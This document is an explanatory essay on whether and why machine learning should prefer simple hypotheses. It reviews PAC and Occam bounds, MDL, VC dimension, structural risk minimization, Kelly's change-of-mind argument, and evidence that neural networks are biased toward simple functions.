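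In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos takes the idea further by estimating the error of a hypothesis from the search that led to it, so the same hypothesis can have different expected errors depending on how the learner found it. This matches how people judge evidence. Suppose one analyst tries three formulas and another tries three million, and they end up with the same formula and the same fit. If both listed their formulas beforehand and used 1,000 examples, the margin of error is 4.9 points after three attempts and 9.6 after three million. Domingos reports that two versions of the method significantly improved the accuracy of a rule-learning program.

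If length has no connection of its own with error, whether shorter hypotheses predict better is an empirical question, and the answer may vary. Experiments on decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of tests to it, have produced evidence for and against preferring smaller trees. Webb's *Occam's Razor in Machine Learning* describes software that reduces the prediction error of finished trees by adding complexity to them. Esmeir and Markovitch's *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper* reports convincing evidence for preferring smaller trees, based on samples of the trees that agree with the training data in many real-world domains. Both findings could be correct, because carefully placed extra branches may help even if a large tree picked at random from those that fit the training data tends to predict worse than a small one.

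### An algorithm that prefers complexity

In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann proved a formal version of the objection, in response to the common claim that learning theory justifies Occam's razor. Kearns and Vazirani, for instance, present the result about short hypotheses as a formal justification of the principle, though only in a restricted setting. In this literature, an *Occam algorithm* is an efficient method that always returns a fairly short hypothesis agreeing with all the examples. The length limit restricts how many hypotheses it can choose from. Herrmann's "anti-Occam" algorithm chooses from equally many hypotheses, but from the most complex ones.

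Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible inputs and 2^1,024 possible functions. Suppose one learner considers only the 1,000 functions with the shortest descriptions, and another considers only the 1,000 with the longest. For either learner, the chance that at least one of its functions has a true error above 10 per cent yet agrees with all 100 random examples is at most 1,000 × 0.9^100, which is below 3 per cent. Herrmann argues that if the original theorem justified favouring simple hypotheses, this very similar one would justify favouring complex ones, so neither theorem justifies a preference.

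Neither guarantee ensures that a list of 1,000 functions contains one that agrees with the examples. Herrmann argues that an Occam algorithm must therefore rely on the unstated assumption that the hypothesis class is full of functions similar enough to the target to match it on the sample. If so, any list of the same size would work.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reject this part of the argument. By definition, an Occam algorithm's limit on hypothesis length is at least the length of the target function, so the target is always among its candidates. A learner who doesn't know the target's length can start with the shortest hypotheses and raise the limit until one fits. The learner can't start with the longest ones, because there is usually no longest description. For example, adding "and 1 = 1" to a rule makes it longer without changing what it does.

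They also consider an anti-Occam learner that admits every function above a certain description length, which is nearly all functions, to be sure of including the target. With 20 yes-or-no features, this learner needs about 6.9 million examples to guarantee an error below 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, although only about a million different inputs exist. If the target takes 100 bits to describe, an Occam learner that finds a hypothesis no longer than the target needs about 690 examples for the same guarantee.

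This difference is real, but it depends on the target having a short description. Most functions of 20 features take about a million bits to describe, and the Occam learner would also need millions of examples to learn one of those. The reply therefore shows that starting with short hypotheses helps when the truth is short, but not that the truth is usually short.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis concede to Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simpler hypotheses more credible, and they say that the faults of his anti-Occam algorithm do not defeat his general argument. In their view, description length is a convenient way to order hypotheses so that a learner can work through them starting with the shortest, but any other whole-number measure with a lowest value could in principle do the same. They even suggest that the remarks about Occam's razor in the original 1987 paper were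 "decorative prose". Shalizi, who sympathizes with much of their reply, thinks they are unfair to call the anti-Occam algorithm ill-defined. It seems to him well defined, though it depends on how one writes the hypotheses down, just as Occam algorithms do.

Herrmann also objected that the theorem's converse, that every learnable class of functions has an Occam algorithm, would be more interesting. Board and Pitt had already proved this for a wide range of classes in 1990. Keinath-Esmail and Louis still don't count it as a justification, because it shows only that an Occam algorithm exists for such a class, not that it beats the alternatives.

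### Simplicity as shorthand for background knowledge

Scientists often appeal to simplicity successfully, which is puzzling if simplicity has no weight of its own. The philosopher John Norton (2021) explains this in *Simplicity as a Surrogate* by treating "simple" as shorthand for facts about the subject that the speaker hasn't spelled out. This is part of his *material theory of induction*, which holds that facts about a particular domain, rather than any universal rule of inference, support our inferences beyond the data.

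His first example is a line of bird footprints on a beach, alternating left and right. One bird probably made them. A flock of one-legged birds, each touching down once, would also explain them, but one bird is simpler. Farther on, many tracks criss-cross the sand. A single very busy bird would be the hypothesis with the fewest causes, yet almost everyone would infer a flock. Knowing that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common leads us to a sensible answer in both cases, while preferring fewer birds does so only in the first. The example is a weaker objection to measuring simplicity by description length, because a full description of the busy bird has to include all its flights between tracks.

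Curve fitting is a better test, because the usual measure of simplicity there is the number of coefficients. Norton generates points from the line y = x with very little noise, then replaces x with z, the angle whose sine is x. The same points now lie on the curve y = sin z, which no polynomial matches exactly. Polynomials in z up to the fourth degree closely fit the points within the range of the data, but diverge from the curve as soon as they leave it. A learner who had kept x would have found the right line with two coefficients.

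Scientists often change scales like this, so the problem of the two languages also arises in practice. Decibels and stellar magnitudes, for example, are both logarithmic. If a signal fades because a medium absorbs it, the logarithm of its intensity falls in a straight line with distance. If it fades because it spreads out, its intensity falls as the inverse square of distance, and the line is straight only when distance is on a logarithmic scale too. Someone looking for the straightest line has to choose the axes first, and can choose them well only by knowing something about the cause.

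Background knowledge can also determine the order in which people try hypotheses. Nineteenth-century astronomers who spotted a new comet first fitted a parabola to its path, then an ellipse if the parabola failed, and then a hyperbola. They began with a parabola rather than a straight line because they knew that most comets have very elongated orbits, which are hard to tell from a parabola when the comet is near the sun. Counting coefficients would also put the parabola before the ellipse, since a parabola has one fewer free coefficient. But an ellipse and a hyperbola have equally many, so counting doesn't explain why astronomers tried the ellipse before the hyperbola. Norton suggests they did so because a comet on an ellipse keeps coming back, so we are more likely to see it.

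Tides are a case where the truth is known to be complicated. The US agency that predicts them uses a standard set of 37 waves for coastal regions, and some estuaries need more than a hundred. A general-purpose method would add up waves with frequencies of 1, 2, 3 and so on until the total matched the record. Norton found no serious attempt to do this in a century and a half of work on tides. Since the 1860s, forecasters have taken the frequencies from the movements of the moon and sun, and from how shallow water distorts the tide. The largest wave at Annapolis, for example, has a period of about 12 hours and 25 minutes, half the time that a point on the turning earth takes to come back into line with the moon. The 37-wave formula is credible because most of its waves have a known cause.

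Norton's account fits these cases well, but it leaves open where the background knowledge came from. Astronomers had to infer the law of gravity from data too, and a defender of simplicity will suspect that a preference for simple laws helped them. Norton would look for earlier facts behind that inference. He does allow simplicity a practical role in the search for hypotheses. When Edwin Hubble proposed in 1929 that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance, a straight line was a good first guess even if linear laws are no more likely to be true than others, because it would take much less new data to refute a wrong line than a wrong tenth-degree curve.

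### Whether to choose a single hypothesis at all

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to Occam's razor as a guide to decisions. They are criticizing a proposed measure of intelligence that, like Solomonoff's prior, gives simpler environments more weight. They find the word "simplicity" rather vague and think people interpret it in enormously different ways. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

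The charge of vagueness fairly applies to much everyday use of Occam's razor, but less to MDL or Solomonoff's prior, where description length is exact once the language is fixed. Dominitz and Manski themselves accept that simplicity can be well defined when it refers to how much computation an algorithm needs.

Their more interesting complaint is that a decision maker doesn't need to pick one hypothesis, which is all the razor helps with. If several fit the evidence, the decision maker can work out what each one implies. Missing data, their main concern, illustrates this. Suppose two-thirds of people answer a survey and half of those say yes. The simplest assumption is that the others would have answered the same way, which gives 50 per cent. Without that assumption, the true figure could be anything from 33 to 67 per cent, and a larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow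 the range. Choosing the simplest hypothesis hides this uncertainty from whoever has to act on the result. A planner could instead discard any action that some alternative equals or beats under every possible figure, and then choose among the rest. Dominitz and Manski admit that there is no single best way to make that final choice.

This advice works when the possibilities are few enough to examine. A learner facing the 2^1,024 functions of ten yes-or-no features can't weigh them all equally, because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that it would then learn nothing about inputs it hasn't seen. It has to favour some functions over others before it sees the data. The mathematics doesn't single out any ranking of individual hypotheses as correct, so a sceptic can fairly ask why the ranking should follow length. Norton's advice is to use knowledge of the subject, but a learner with little such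 knowledge still needs a ranking. Sterkenburg argues that a preference for simplicity can still be justified if simplicity is treated as a property of whole hypothesis classes, without assuming that the truth is simple.

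## The view that preferring simplicity is a sound strategy even if the truth is complex

Grünwald argues that a learner can choose a simple hypothesis without believing it. When critics ask what good simple models are in a complex world, he replies that MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim about what the world is like. A strategy can be "clever" or "stupid", but it cannot be true or false. He considers it clever to start with simple hypotheses when the sample is small, even if the process behind the data is very complex.

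Defenders of this view have to name a goal and show that preferring simplicity serves it whatever the truth turns out to be. They don't need simple hypotheses to be more likely, as Solomonoff's followers do, but they have to claim more than the sceptics, who say that any short list of hypotheses would do as well. Statisticians have mostly chosen the goal of predicting well. The philosopher Kevin Kelly's goal is to reach the true theory with as few changes of mind as possible.

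### A real effect that is better left out

Suppose that a fertilizer raises the yield of a plot by β on average, and that other causes make yields vary from plot to plot with a standard deviation of σ. A forecaster who already knows the average yield of untreated plots wants to predict the yields of treated ones. Ignoring the fertilizer makes every prediction too low by β, which adds β² to the average squared error. The alternative is to estimate the effect from n treated plots. That estimate is right on average, but it varies from sample to sample, and this adds σ²/n to the average squared error. Including the effect therefore improves the predictions only if

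β² > σ²/n.

Let β be 0.1 and σ be 1, so that ignoring the fertilizer adds 0.01 to the expected squared error. With 25 plots, estimating its effect adds 0.04, four times as much. The two amounts are equal at 100 plots, and at 400 plots estimating adds only 0.0025. The forecaster should therefore leave the effect out until there are more than 100 plots, even if everyone knows that the fertilizer works. With fewer plots, the estimate is so imprecise that assuming an effect of zero gives a smaller error on average.

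The forecaster can also use only part of the estimated effect. At 100 plots, using half of it gives a loss of 0.005, which is half the loss from using all or none of it. This is a milder form of the same preference for simplicity, like Wilson's penalty on the higher powers of a polynomial. However, the best fraction depends on β, which the forecaster doesn't know.

*To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) cites a general result that Wu, Harris and McAuley proved in 2007 for linear formulas with many inputs. A formula that leaves out real effects can predict better than the true one when those effects are small, the sample is small, or the omitted inputs hardly vary.

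The same arithmetic explains how a learner can start with simple hypotheses and still end up with complex ones. In one of Grünwald's examples, the data follow the curve y = eˣ plus some noise, for x between −1 and 1. No polynomial equals eˣ, so a learner who considers only polynomials has only false hypotheses. But a straight line can stay within about 0.28 of the curve, a quadratic within 0.045, and a cubic within 0.006. Each further power of x adds a smaller correction. Like the fertilizer, each correction is a real effect that the learner should leave out until there are enough data to measure it. If the x-values are evenly spread and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the quadratic correction becomes worth including after about 40 observations, the cubic one after about 1,400, and the fourth-degree one after about 91,000. MDL also chooses higher-degree polynomials as data accumulate,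 and Grünwald notes that they come ever closer to the true curve.

Grünwald adds that a small class of models lets the learner see how well it is doing. The quadratic that best fits a moderately large sample will probably predict new data about as well as it fits the sample, however complex the truth is. The best fit among all polynomials gives no such indication, because some polynomial passes through every point in the sample whatever the source. The learner can therefore notice when too small a class limits its accuracy, but too large a class can ruin its predictions without warning, even if the class contains the truth.

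MDL does not always carry out this strategy well. Grünwald warns that it may fail to find the best available hypothesis when all of them describe the source poorly, and he and Langford constructed classification problems in which it behaves quite unreasonably. Grünwald calls this "a bit ironic", since Rissanen designed MDL not to depend on any hypothesis being true. A heavier complexity penalty, like the one in the Occam bound, protects against this failure, but the learner then needs a way to decide how heavy to make it.

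### Capacity and what it guarantees

The fertilizer rule depends on β, which the forecaster doesn't know. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees that hold for any source of data and depend on the capacity of the hypothesis class. The standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis.

A class *shatters* a set of points if its hypotheses can produce every possible labelling of those points as "yes" or "no". The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter. The straight borders that might separate seabass from other pictures are one such class. They can produce all eight labellings of three points that don't lie on a line. They can't shatter the four corners of a square, because no straight border puts two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other. They can't shatter any other set of four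 points either, so the VC dimension of this class is 3.

Classes with more adjustable coefficients usually have a higher VC dimension, but not always. The sine waves sin(αx) have only one coefficient, α, yet their VC dimension is infinite, because α can be chosen to match any labelling of any number of suitably placed points. Grünwald gives a related example from research on perception. Fechner's law and Stevens's law both relate perceived brightness to light intensity, with two coefficients each. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample. Stevens's law fitted better 67 per cent of the time, even though Fechner's law had generated the data, because Stevens's law can fit more patterns.

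Let d be the VC dimension of a class, m the number of examples, and δ the risk of failure that the learner accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class has a training error within ε of its true error, where ε is a constant times

√[ (d + ln(1/δ)) / m ].

This resembles the Occam bound, with capacity in place of description length. Suppose the learner picks the hypothesis with the lowest training error. Its true error is at most ε above its training error, which is no higher than the training error of the best hypothesis in the class. The best hypothesis's training error is at most ε above its true error, so the learner's true error is at most 2ε above the lowest in the class. If d is infinite, no sample is large enough to give this guarantee for every source.

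Sterkenburg bases his "core argument" for simplicity on this result. A learner should want a guarantee that the chosen hypothesis is nearly the best in the class and that its training error is a fair indication of its true error. Only a class of limited capacity provides these guarantees, and lower capacity makes them stronger, so the learner should keep the class simple. This argument doesn't assume that the truth is simple. Capacity, unlike description length, also doesn't depend on the choice of language.

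However, a learner who followed this advice all the way would choose a class with a single hypothesis and have nothing left to learn. The guarantee compares the chosen hypothesis only with others in the class, and even the best straight border may be a very bad way to recognize seabass. Sterkenburg accepts that knowledge of the subject has to limit how far the learner simplifies. He also worries that the advice no longer fits practice. When Yann LeCun and colleagues designed a network to read handwritten digits in 1989, they cut the number of adjustable parameters as far as they could, partly to lower its VC dimension. Designers of deep networks now generally start with very rich classes.

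### Structural risk minimization

A second method from Vapnik and Chervonenkis, *structural risk minimization*, allows a learner to use a rich class and keep a weaker form of both guarantees. The learner first divides the class into a sequence of smaller classes with increasing capacity, such as polynomials of degree 1, then 2, then 3. Each class k gets a weight wₖ in advance, and the weights add up to at most 1. As in the Occam bound, these weights divide the accepted risk of failure. The error term for a class with VC dimension dₖ is then a constant times

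√[ (dₖ + ln(1/wₖ) + ln(1/δ)) / m ].

The learner picks the hypothesis with the smallest sum of training error and error term. It picks a cubic over a quadratic only if the cubic lowers the training error by more than it raises the error term. As the sample grows, the error terms shrink, so complex hypotheses need a smaller advantage in fit to be chosen. Adding such a penalty is a form of *regularization*.

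In 2026, Sterkenburg extended his argument to learners who want to use a class with infinite VC dimension, such as all polynomials. He argues that such a learner should want the two guarantees and can have them only by giving up some fit in return for lower capacity, so the learner should make this trade.

In support of the first premise, he proves that a learner who only minimizes training error can't have the guarantees. For example, a source might have twice as many equally likely inputs as the sample has examples, with a third of the labels wrong at random and a class rich enough to match any labelling of these inputs. In a large sample, about 61 per cent of the examples have an input that appears only once. The learner copies the labels of all these examples, including the third that are wrong. These copied mistakes alone put its true error, on average, about 3 percentage points above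 the lowest possible. Ten times as much data doesn't solve the problem, because a source with ten times as many inputs produces the same excess error.

Sterkenburg concedes that this does not prove his premise, since some other method might provide similar guarantees without an explicit penalty. One candidate is cross-validation, which tests hypotheses on examples held back from training. He suggests that if it performed very similarly, the conclusion might weaken to the claim that learners should behave as if they were trading fit for simplicity.

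### The objection from complex worlds

Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, argue that a penalty on complexity can also slow learning. They consider a simple class S and a complex class C, neither of which contains the other. In the "simple world", a member of S generates the data, with a little noise added; in the "complex world", a member of C does. The learner succeeds by picking a hypothesis from the class that generated the data.

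The two classes have error terms ε(S) and ε(C), and Δ is the gap between the lowest true errors they can achieve. Without a penalty, a learner is guaranteed to succeed, apart from the accepted risk of failure, once ε(S) + ε(C) < Δ. With the penalty, the condition becomes 2ε(S) < Δ in the simple world and 2ε(C) < Δ in the complex one. Since ε(S) is smaller, the penalty lowers the number of examples needed for this guarantee in the simple world and raises it in the complex one.

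For instance, suppose the classes have VC dimensions of 5 and 50, and the gap is 0.2 on an error scale from 0 to 1. At 95 per cent confidence, their formula requires roughly the following numbers of examples.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple world | 18,200 | 4,800 |
| Complex world | 18,200 | 42,700 |

A defender of the penalty then seems to be assuming that the world is simple. But Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues themselves point out that these numbers of examples are sufficient, not necessarily required, so a learner may succeed with far fewer. Sterkenburg therefore thinks it may go too far to say that the penalty provably slows learning when the world is complex.

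The result also depends on what counts as success, and the same error terms give a different comparison if the goal is to predict well. A learner with too few examples may predict better with a false hypothesis from S than with a badly estimated one from C, just as the forecaster did better by ignoring the fertilizer. In the complex world, the chosen hypothesis is guaranteed a true error at most 2ε(C) above that of the best hypothesis, with or without the penalty. In the simple world, the penalty lowers this bound from ε(S) + ε(C) to 2ε(S).

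### A bet with little to lose

Dividing a class into smaller ones has a drawback, because the learner has to spread the accepted risk of failure over all of them. Sterkenburg argues that this drawback is small compared with the possible gain. He takes the idea from work on MDL, where it is called *luckiness*. The learner orders the classes and hopes that a good hypothesis appears early. The guarantee becomes much stronger if one does and slightly weaker otherwise.

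He illustrates this with 100 nested classes that have VC dimensions from 1 to 100. Each class has a weight of 1/100, and δ is 0.05. A learner without a penalty treats the largest class as a single class, so its error term is proportional to √(100 + ln 20), or √103.0. If class 25 already contains the best hypothesis, the error term with the penalty is proportional to √(25 + ln 100 + ln 20), or √32.6, which is 0.56 times as large. If only class 100 contains the best hypothesis, the error term with the penalty is proportional to √107.6, which is 1.02 times as large as without it.

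| First class that contains the best hypothesis | Error term, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.75 |
| 75 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.02 |

The complexity penalty improves the guarantee if the best hypothesis is in any of the first 95 classes. If it is in class 25, the improvement is equivalent to having about three times as many examples. In the worst case, the penalty is equivalent to losing about 4 per cent of the examples. The penalty can therefore make sense even for a learner who expects the best hypothesis to be complex. If the learner thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that only class 100 will do and a 10 per cent chance that class 25 is enough, the penalty still makes the error term smaller on average.

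The calculation doesn't determine which hypotheses belong in the early classes. Grünwald admits that a very large class can be divided up in different, equally justified ways, which may lead to different conclusions on small samples. Knowledge of the subject helps here, as Norton would expect, because it makes the bet more likely to succeed. But the learner risks little by making the bet even without that knowledge.

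A small loss in the worst case is not very reassuring by itself. The learner turned to structural risk minimization because the full class was too rich for a useful guarantee, and a guarantee 2 per cent weaker is not useful either. Sterkenburg's argument therefore also needs the guarantee that training error indicates true error. For the early classes, this guarantee is strong whether the learner is lucky or not, so a hypothesis from an early class with a low training error gives the learner some reason to rely on it. A learner who loses the bet will probably find out. A high training error suggests that the true error is high too, and that the learner should look for a better set of hypotheses. If the method picks a hypothesis from a late class despite the larger penalty, that is a strong sign that the bet has failed.

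This guarantee describes how often the method gives misleading results, over all the samples that the source might produce. It doesn't give a 95 per cent probability that the chosen hypothesis is as good as it looks. Sterkenburg acknowledges that it takes a further step of reasoning to get from the guarantee to a conclusion about that hypothesis, though he accepts that such guarantees can justify a method. In practice, people usually also check the chosen hypothesis on fresh examples.

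### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, objects that arguments about overfitting don't help anyone find a true theory. He writes that even if God told you the true formula but left its coefficients blank, estimating them from a small sample might give worse predictions than using a simpler, false formula. That is a reason to use the simpler formula, but not to believe it. Accurate predictions are also not enough for someone who wants to know what a change would do. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, give the example of predicting cancer rates from the number of ashtrays. These predictions may be accurate but are a very poor guide to what would happen if a government banned ashtrays.

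Kelly proposes connecting simplicity with truth by comparing how many times different scientists might have to change their minds before reaching the truth. He rejects two common alternatives. The first is that simplicity indicates which theory is true. Kelly objects that a rule that always favours simple theories gives the same advice whatever the truth is, like a thermometer with no mercury. The second is that scientists who start with simple theories eventually reach the truth. He considers this too weak, because scientists who start with complex theories can eventually reach it too.

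His main example is a machine that emits particles at irregular intervals and will eventually stop, though nobody knows when. A scientist has to say how many particles it will emit in total. The answer can change as often as necessary, but it must eventually settle on the right number. Suppose two particles have appeared. A cautious scientist follows Occam's razor and says "two", while a bold one expects another and says "three".

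| What happens | Cautious scientist | Bold scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Two particles have appeared | Two | Three |
| A long silence follows | Two | Two (first change) |
| A third particle appears | Three (first change) | Three (second change) |
| After another silence, a fourth appears | Four (second change) | Four (third change) |

The bold scientist has to give up "three" at some point during the silence, because otherwise the answer would stay wrong forever if the machine had already stopped. But the third particle may appear just after that change. From then on, each new particle can force both scientists to change their answers once, so the bold scientist still ends up with one more change in total, even though "three" was closer to the final count than "two" was.

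Kelly and Mayo-Wilson generalize the particles to *effects*. An effect may take any length of time to show up, but once scientists have seen it, it stays on record. A slight bend in a curve is an effect, because it rules out a straight line but may take a lot of data to detect. So is a reaction between particles that breaks a supposed conservation law. The complexity of a theory is roughly the number of simpler theories that could look right in succession before the evidence points to it. In the particle example, once two particles have appeared, "two" has a complexity of 0 and "four" has a complexity of 2.

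If the true theory has a complexity of n, an unlucky run of evidence can force at least n changes of mind on any method that is sure to reach the truth eventually. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove, under some technical conditions, that the methods that never risk more than this are exactly those that wait until a single theory is the simplest that fits the evidence, adopt it, and keep it for as long as it remains the simplest. A scientist who jumps straight to a theory of complexity n risks n + 1 changes, even if that theory is true. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also show that choosing theories partly at random does no better.

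This measure of complexity depends on the question and the possible evidence, not on the language used to describe the theories. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far is green. Perhaps all emeralds are green, or perhaps those first seen after a certain date will be blue. In a language with a special word for "green if first seen before 2050, and otherwise blue", the theory that predicts a switch in 2050 can have the shorter description. But in either language, a scientist who starts with "all green" will change theories at most once, when a blue emerald turns up. A scientist who starts by predicting a switch in 2050 may have to change twice, first when the emeralds of 2050 turn out green and again if blue ones appear later.

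The argument concerns only the worst case. If the third particle appears straight away, the bold scientist has made no changes and the cautious one has made one. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson accept that Occam's razor does not always win, and that there is no overall limit on the number of changes when the truth can be arbitrarily complex. They compare the worst cases for truths of equal complexity. A scientist with good reason to expect a third particle soon might sensibly risk saying "three".

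### Whether to trust the current theory

Fitzpatrick's main objection is that Kelly's argument gives no reason to trust the theory that a scientist currently holds. People stake their lives on such theories when they board an aircraft. Suppose a rival to current aerodynamics agrees with every observation so far but predicts that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Kelly prefers the standard theory because it is simpler, but on that basis he can say only that holding it first limits the possible number of later changes of mind. Fitzpatrick argues that this gives a passenger no grounds for thinking that the standard theory will predict tomorrow's flight better than one picked at random from all the theories that fit the evidence.

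Fitzpatrick considers two replies on Kelly's behalf. One is that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so efficiency may be the most we can hope for. He agrees that the problem is unsolved, but thinks prediction is so central to science that an account of scientific methods should not leave it out. The other reply is that scientists could assign probabilities to theories in whatever way helps them reach the truth efficiently. Those probabilities would serve a long-run goal, though, and would not have to match what is likely to happen tomorrow.

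The objection seems right to me as a point about belief, but it leaves Kelly's advice about the order of inquiry untouched.

Statistical learning theory offers guarantees about the next prediction, which Kelly's argument does not. But those guarantees apply only if future cases come from the same source as past ones, and under the rival theory of flight they would not.

### Where the guarantees stop

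The assumption of a single stable source can also fail in ordinary use. If someone trains the seabass counter on summer pictures, murkier water or different fish in the winter may make it much less accurate. No bound based on the summer pictures rules this out, even if the class is simple.

The guarantees also apply to classes, not to single hypotheses. A learner could put one complicated polynomial of degree 100 in the first class of the sequence, where it would get the smallest penalty. Sterkenburg says a formal link to the simplicity of individual hypotheses would be nice but doesn't exist. Description length does provide a partial link, because the hypotheses of up to 1,000 bits in a given language form a class with a VC dimension of at most 1,000, and those of up to 5,000 bits form a class with a VC dimension of at most 5,000. A learner who raises the maximum length step by step is therefore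 using a form of structural risk minimization. This is a reason to try a 1,000-bit hypothesis before a 5,000-bit one, although the learner still has to choose the language.

Modern neural networks pose a harder problem. Some are large enough to fit their training data perfectly, yet they predict new examples well without any explicit penalty on complexity. The reasoning behind structural risk minimization implies that such a network's training error should be almost no guide to its true error. Sterkenburg leaves this problem for later work. One possible explanation is that training itself favours simple functions ("Whether trained neural networks prefer simple functions").

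## Whether trained neural networks prefer simple functions

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly nudges them in a direction that reduces the error on the training examples. This method is called *gradient descent*, or *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) if each step uses a small random batch of examples.

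*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) recalls a 2017 demonstration by Zhang and colleagues that image-recognition networks can memorize random labels. When trained on real labels, networks of the same kind predict the labels of new images well. Their capacity is the same in both cases, so the explanation must lie in which function a network ends up with, out of the enormous number that fit the real labels. Many researchers think that networks have a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to fit data with simple functions.

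### What random weights compute

One way to look for a bias toward simple functions is to check what networks compute before training. For example, a single unit with two yes-or-no inputs can start with a constant b, add w₁ if the first input is "yes" and w₂ if the second is "yes", and output "yes" if the total is above zero. If coin tosses set each of b, w₁ and w₂ to +1 or −1, there are eight possible settings. Three make the unit always output "no", and one makes it always output "yes". The other four each give a different function, such as "yes only if both inputs are yes". Ten of the 16 possible functions never appear.

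A network's *prior over functions*, P(f), is the share of random weight settings that compute the function f. For this unit, P(f) is 3/8 for "always no" and zero for "yes if exactly one input is yes". These numbers follow from how the unit turns weights into outputs and how we draw the weights.

### Boolean functions of seven inputs

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this prior for a larger network, with ten layers of 40 units and seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and, as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, measured its complexity K with a formula based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the method behind zip files.

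They then drew 100 million random settings of the weights. P(f) fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose, so the simplest functions appeared repeatedly. If every function were equally likely, a sample of this size would almost certainly contain no repeats.

Earlier studies had found the same pattern, but they couldn't show that it was the reason networks predict well, because they had no good way to change it. Mingard and colleagues found one in networks whose units apply the function tanh. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 1, the bias is strong. If the standard deviation is 8, the network becomes chaotic, meaning that small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the bias is much weaker. (With ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and zero otherwise, the bias hardly changes.)

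The researchers trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. About 2 × 10^19 functions agree with any set of 64 examples, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs.

| Target function | Strongly biased network | Weakly biased network |
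|---|---|---|
| Simple | Predicts much better | Predicts much worse |
| Intermediate | Still better, by a smaller margin | Still worse |
| Very complex | Poor | Poor |

The strongly biased network most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased one typically learned a function more complex than the target. This is good evidence that the bias helps with simple targets. Neither network succeeded on a very complex target, so a simplicity bias can't explain success on one.

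A network with a strong bias toward simplicity might learn a function that is too simple. A function that is wrong on 5 of the 128 inputs still fits the training data if all five mistakes fall in the test half, which happens for about one training set in 35. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K) and this function is six bits simpler than the target, it has 64 times the target's prior probability. The network is then more likely, on average, to learn the slightly wrong function than the right one.

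### Why a strong preference may not be enough

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. It still produced mostly complex functions because there are so many more of them. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the probability a prior gives each function has to fall about that fast to offset this growth.

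| How P(f) falls with K | One 20-bit function against one 100-bit function | All 100-bit functions against all 20-bit functions |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Equally likely | 10^24 times as likely |
| As 2^(−K/2) | 10^12 times as likely | 10^12 times as likely |
| As 2^(−0.9K) | 5 × 10^21 times as likely | 256 times as likely |
| As 2^(−K) | 10^24 times as likely | Equally likely |

Only in the last row does the preference for each simple function fully offset the number of complex ones. The strongly biased network came close to this, since its random settings produced functions of every complexity about equally often, much like the learner that favors no length in the argument for Solomonoff's prior. Mingard and colleagues think this match is the key to neural networks' success. If the prior fell only slightly more slowly, training would usually find one of the many complex functions that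 happen to fit.

They also gave learners 100 training examples and limited the complexity of the functions each could choose. All the learners did best when the limit equaled the target's complexity. As the limit rose above that level, the error of a learner choosing at random grew steadily, as the Occam bound would suggest. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, because it rarely chose complex functions even when they were available. Its bias therefore has much the same effect as the explicit penalty in structural risk minimization.

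Mingard and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the prior from that of training, since large initial weights might simply make gradient descent work badly. They multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by the chance that functions close to the target would fit a random training set. This calculation ignores the training algorithm, yet it predicted the main features of what SGD learned, for both networks and for several targets and training set sizes. That would be surprising if the prior were unimportant.

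Experiments on photographs and handwritten digits gave similar results, though the researchers couldn't repeat the full calculation for networks that large. Increasing the spread of the initial weights made predictions worse. Corrupting a quarter or half of the labels, which made the target more complex, narrowed the gap between the networks.

However, seven-input functions are very small, and the choice of complexity measure matters. Sterkenburg discusses the study in *Solomonoff induction* and points out that any predictor that runs must correspond to some computable measure of description length, even if Kolmogorov complexity itself is objective. The study therefore shows a preference for functions that are short in one particular kind of code. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures, so the finding probably doesn't depend on using Lempel-Ziv compression. But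 all these measures detect fairly obvious regularities, and none would detect every function that a short program can compute.

### Whether the bias comes from the weights or the training

Training may be more likely to find a function if a large share of all possible weight settings produce it. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues proposed a version of this idea, the *volume hypothesis*. It holds that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well on new data take up far more volume than those that predict badly. SGD would then be only a quick way to find a typical solution. Given unlimited time, "guess and check", which draws random weights until a setting fits the training data, would produce a network about as good.

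Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish this from the related claim that SGD finds each function about as often as a Bayesian learner with prior P(f) would. The two claims make similar predictions because initial weights are usually drawn from a uniform or Gaussian distribution.

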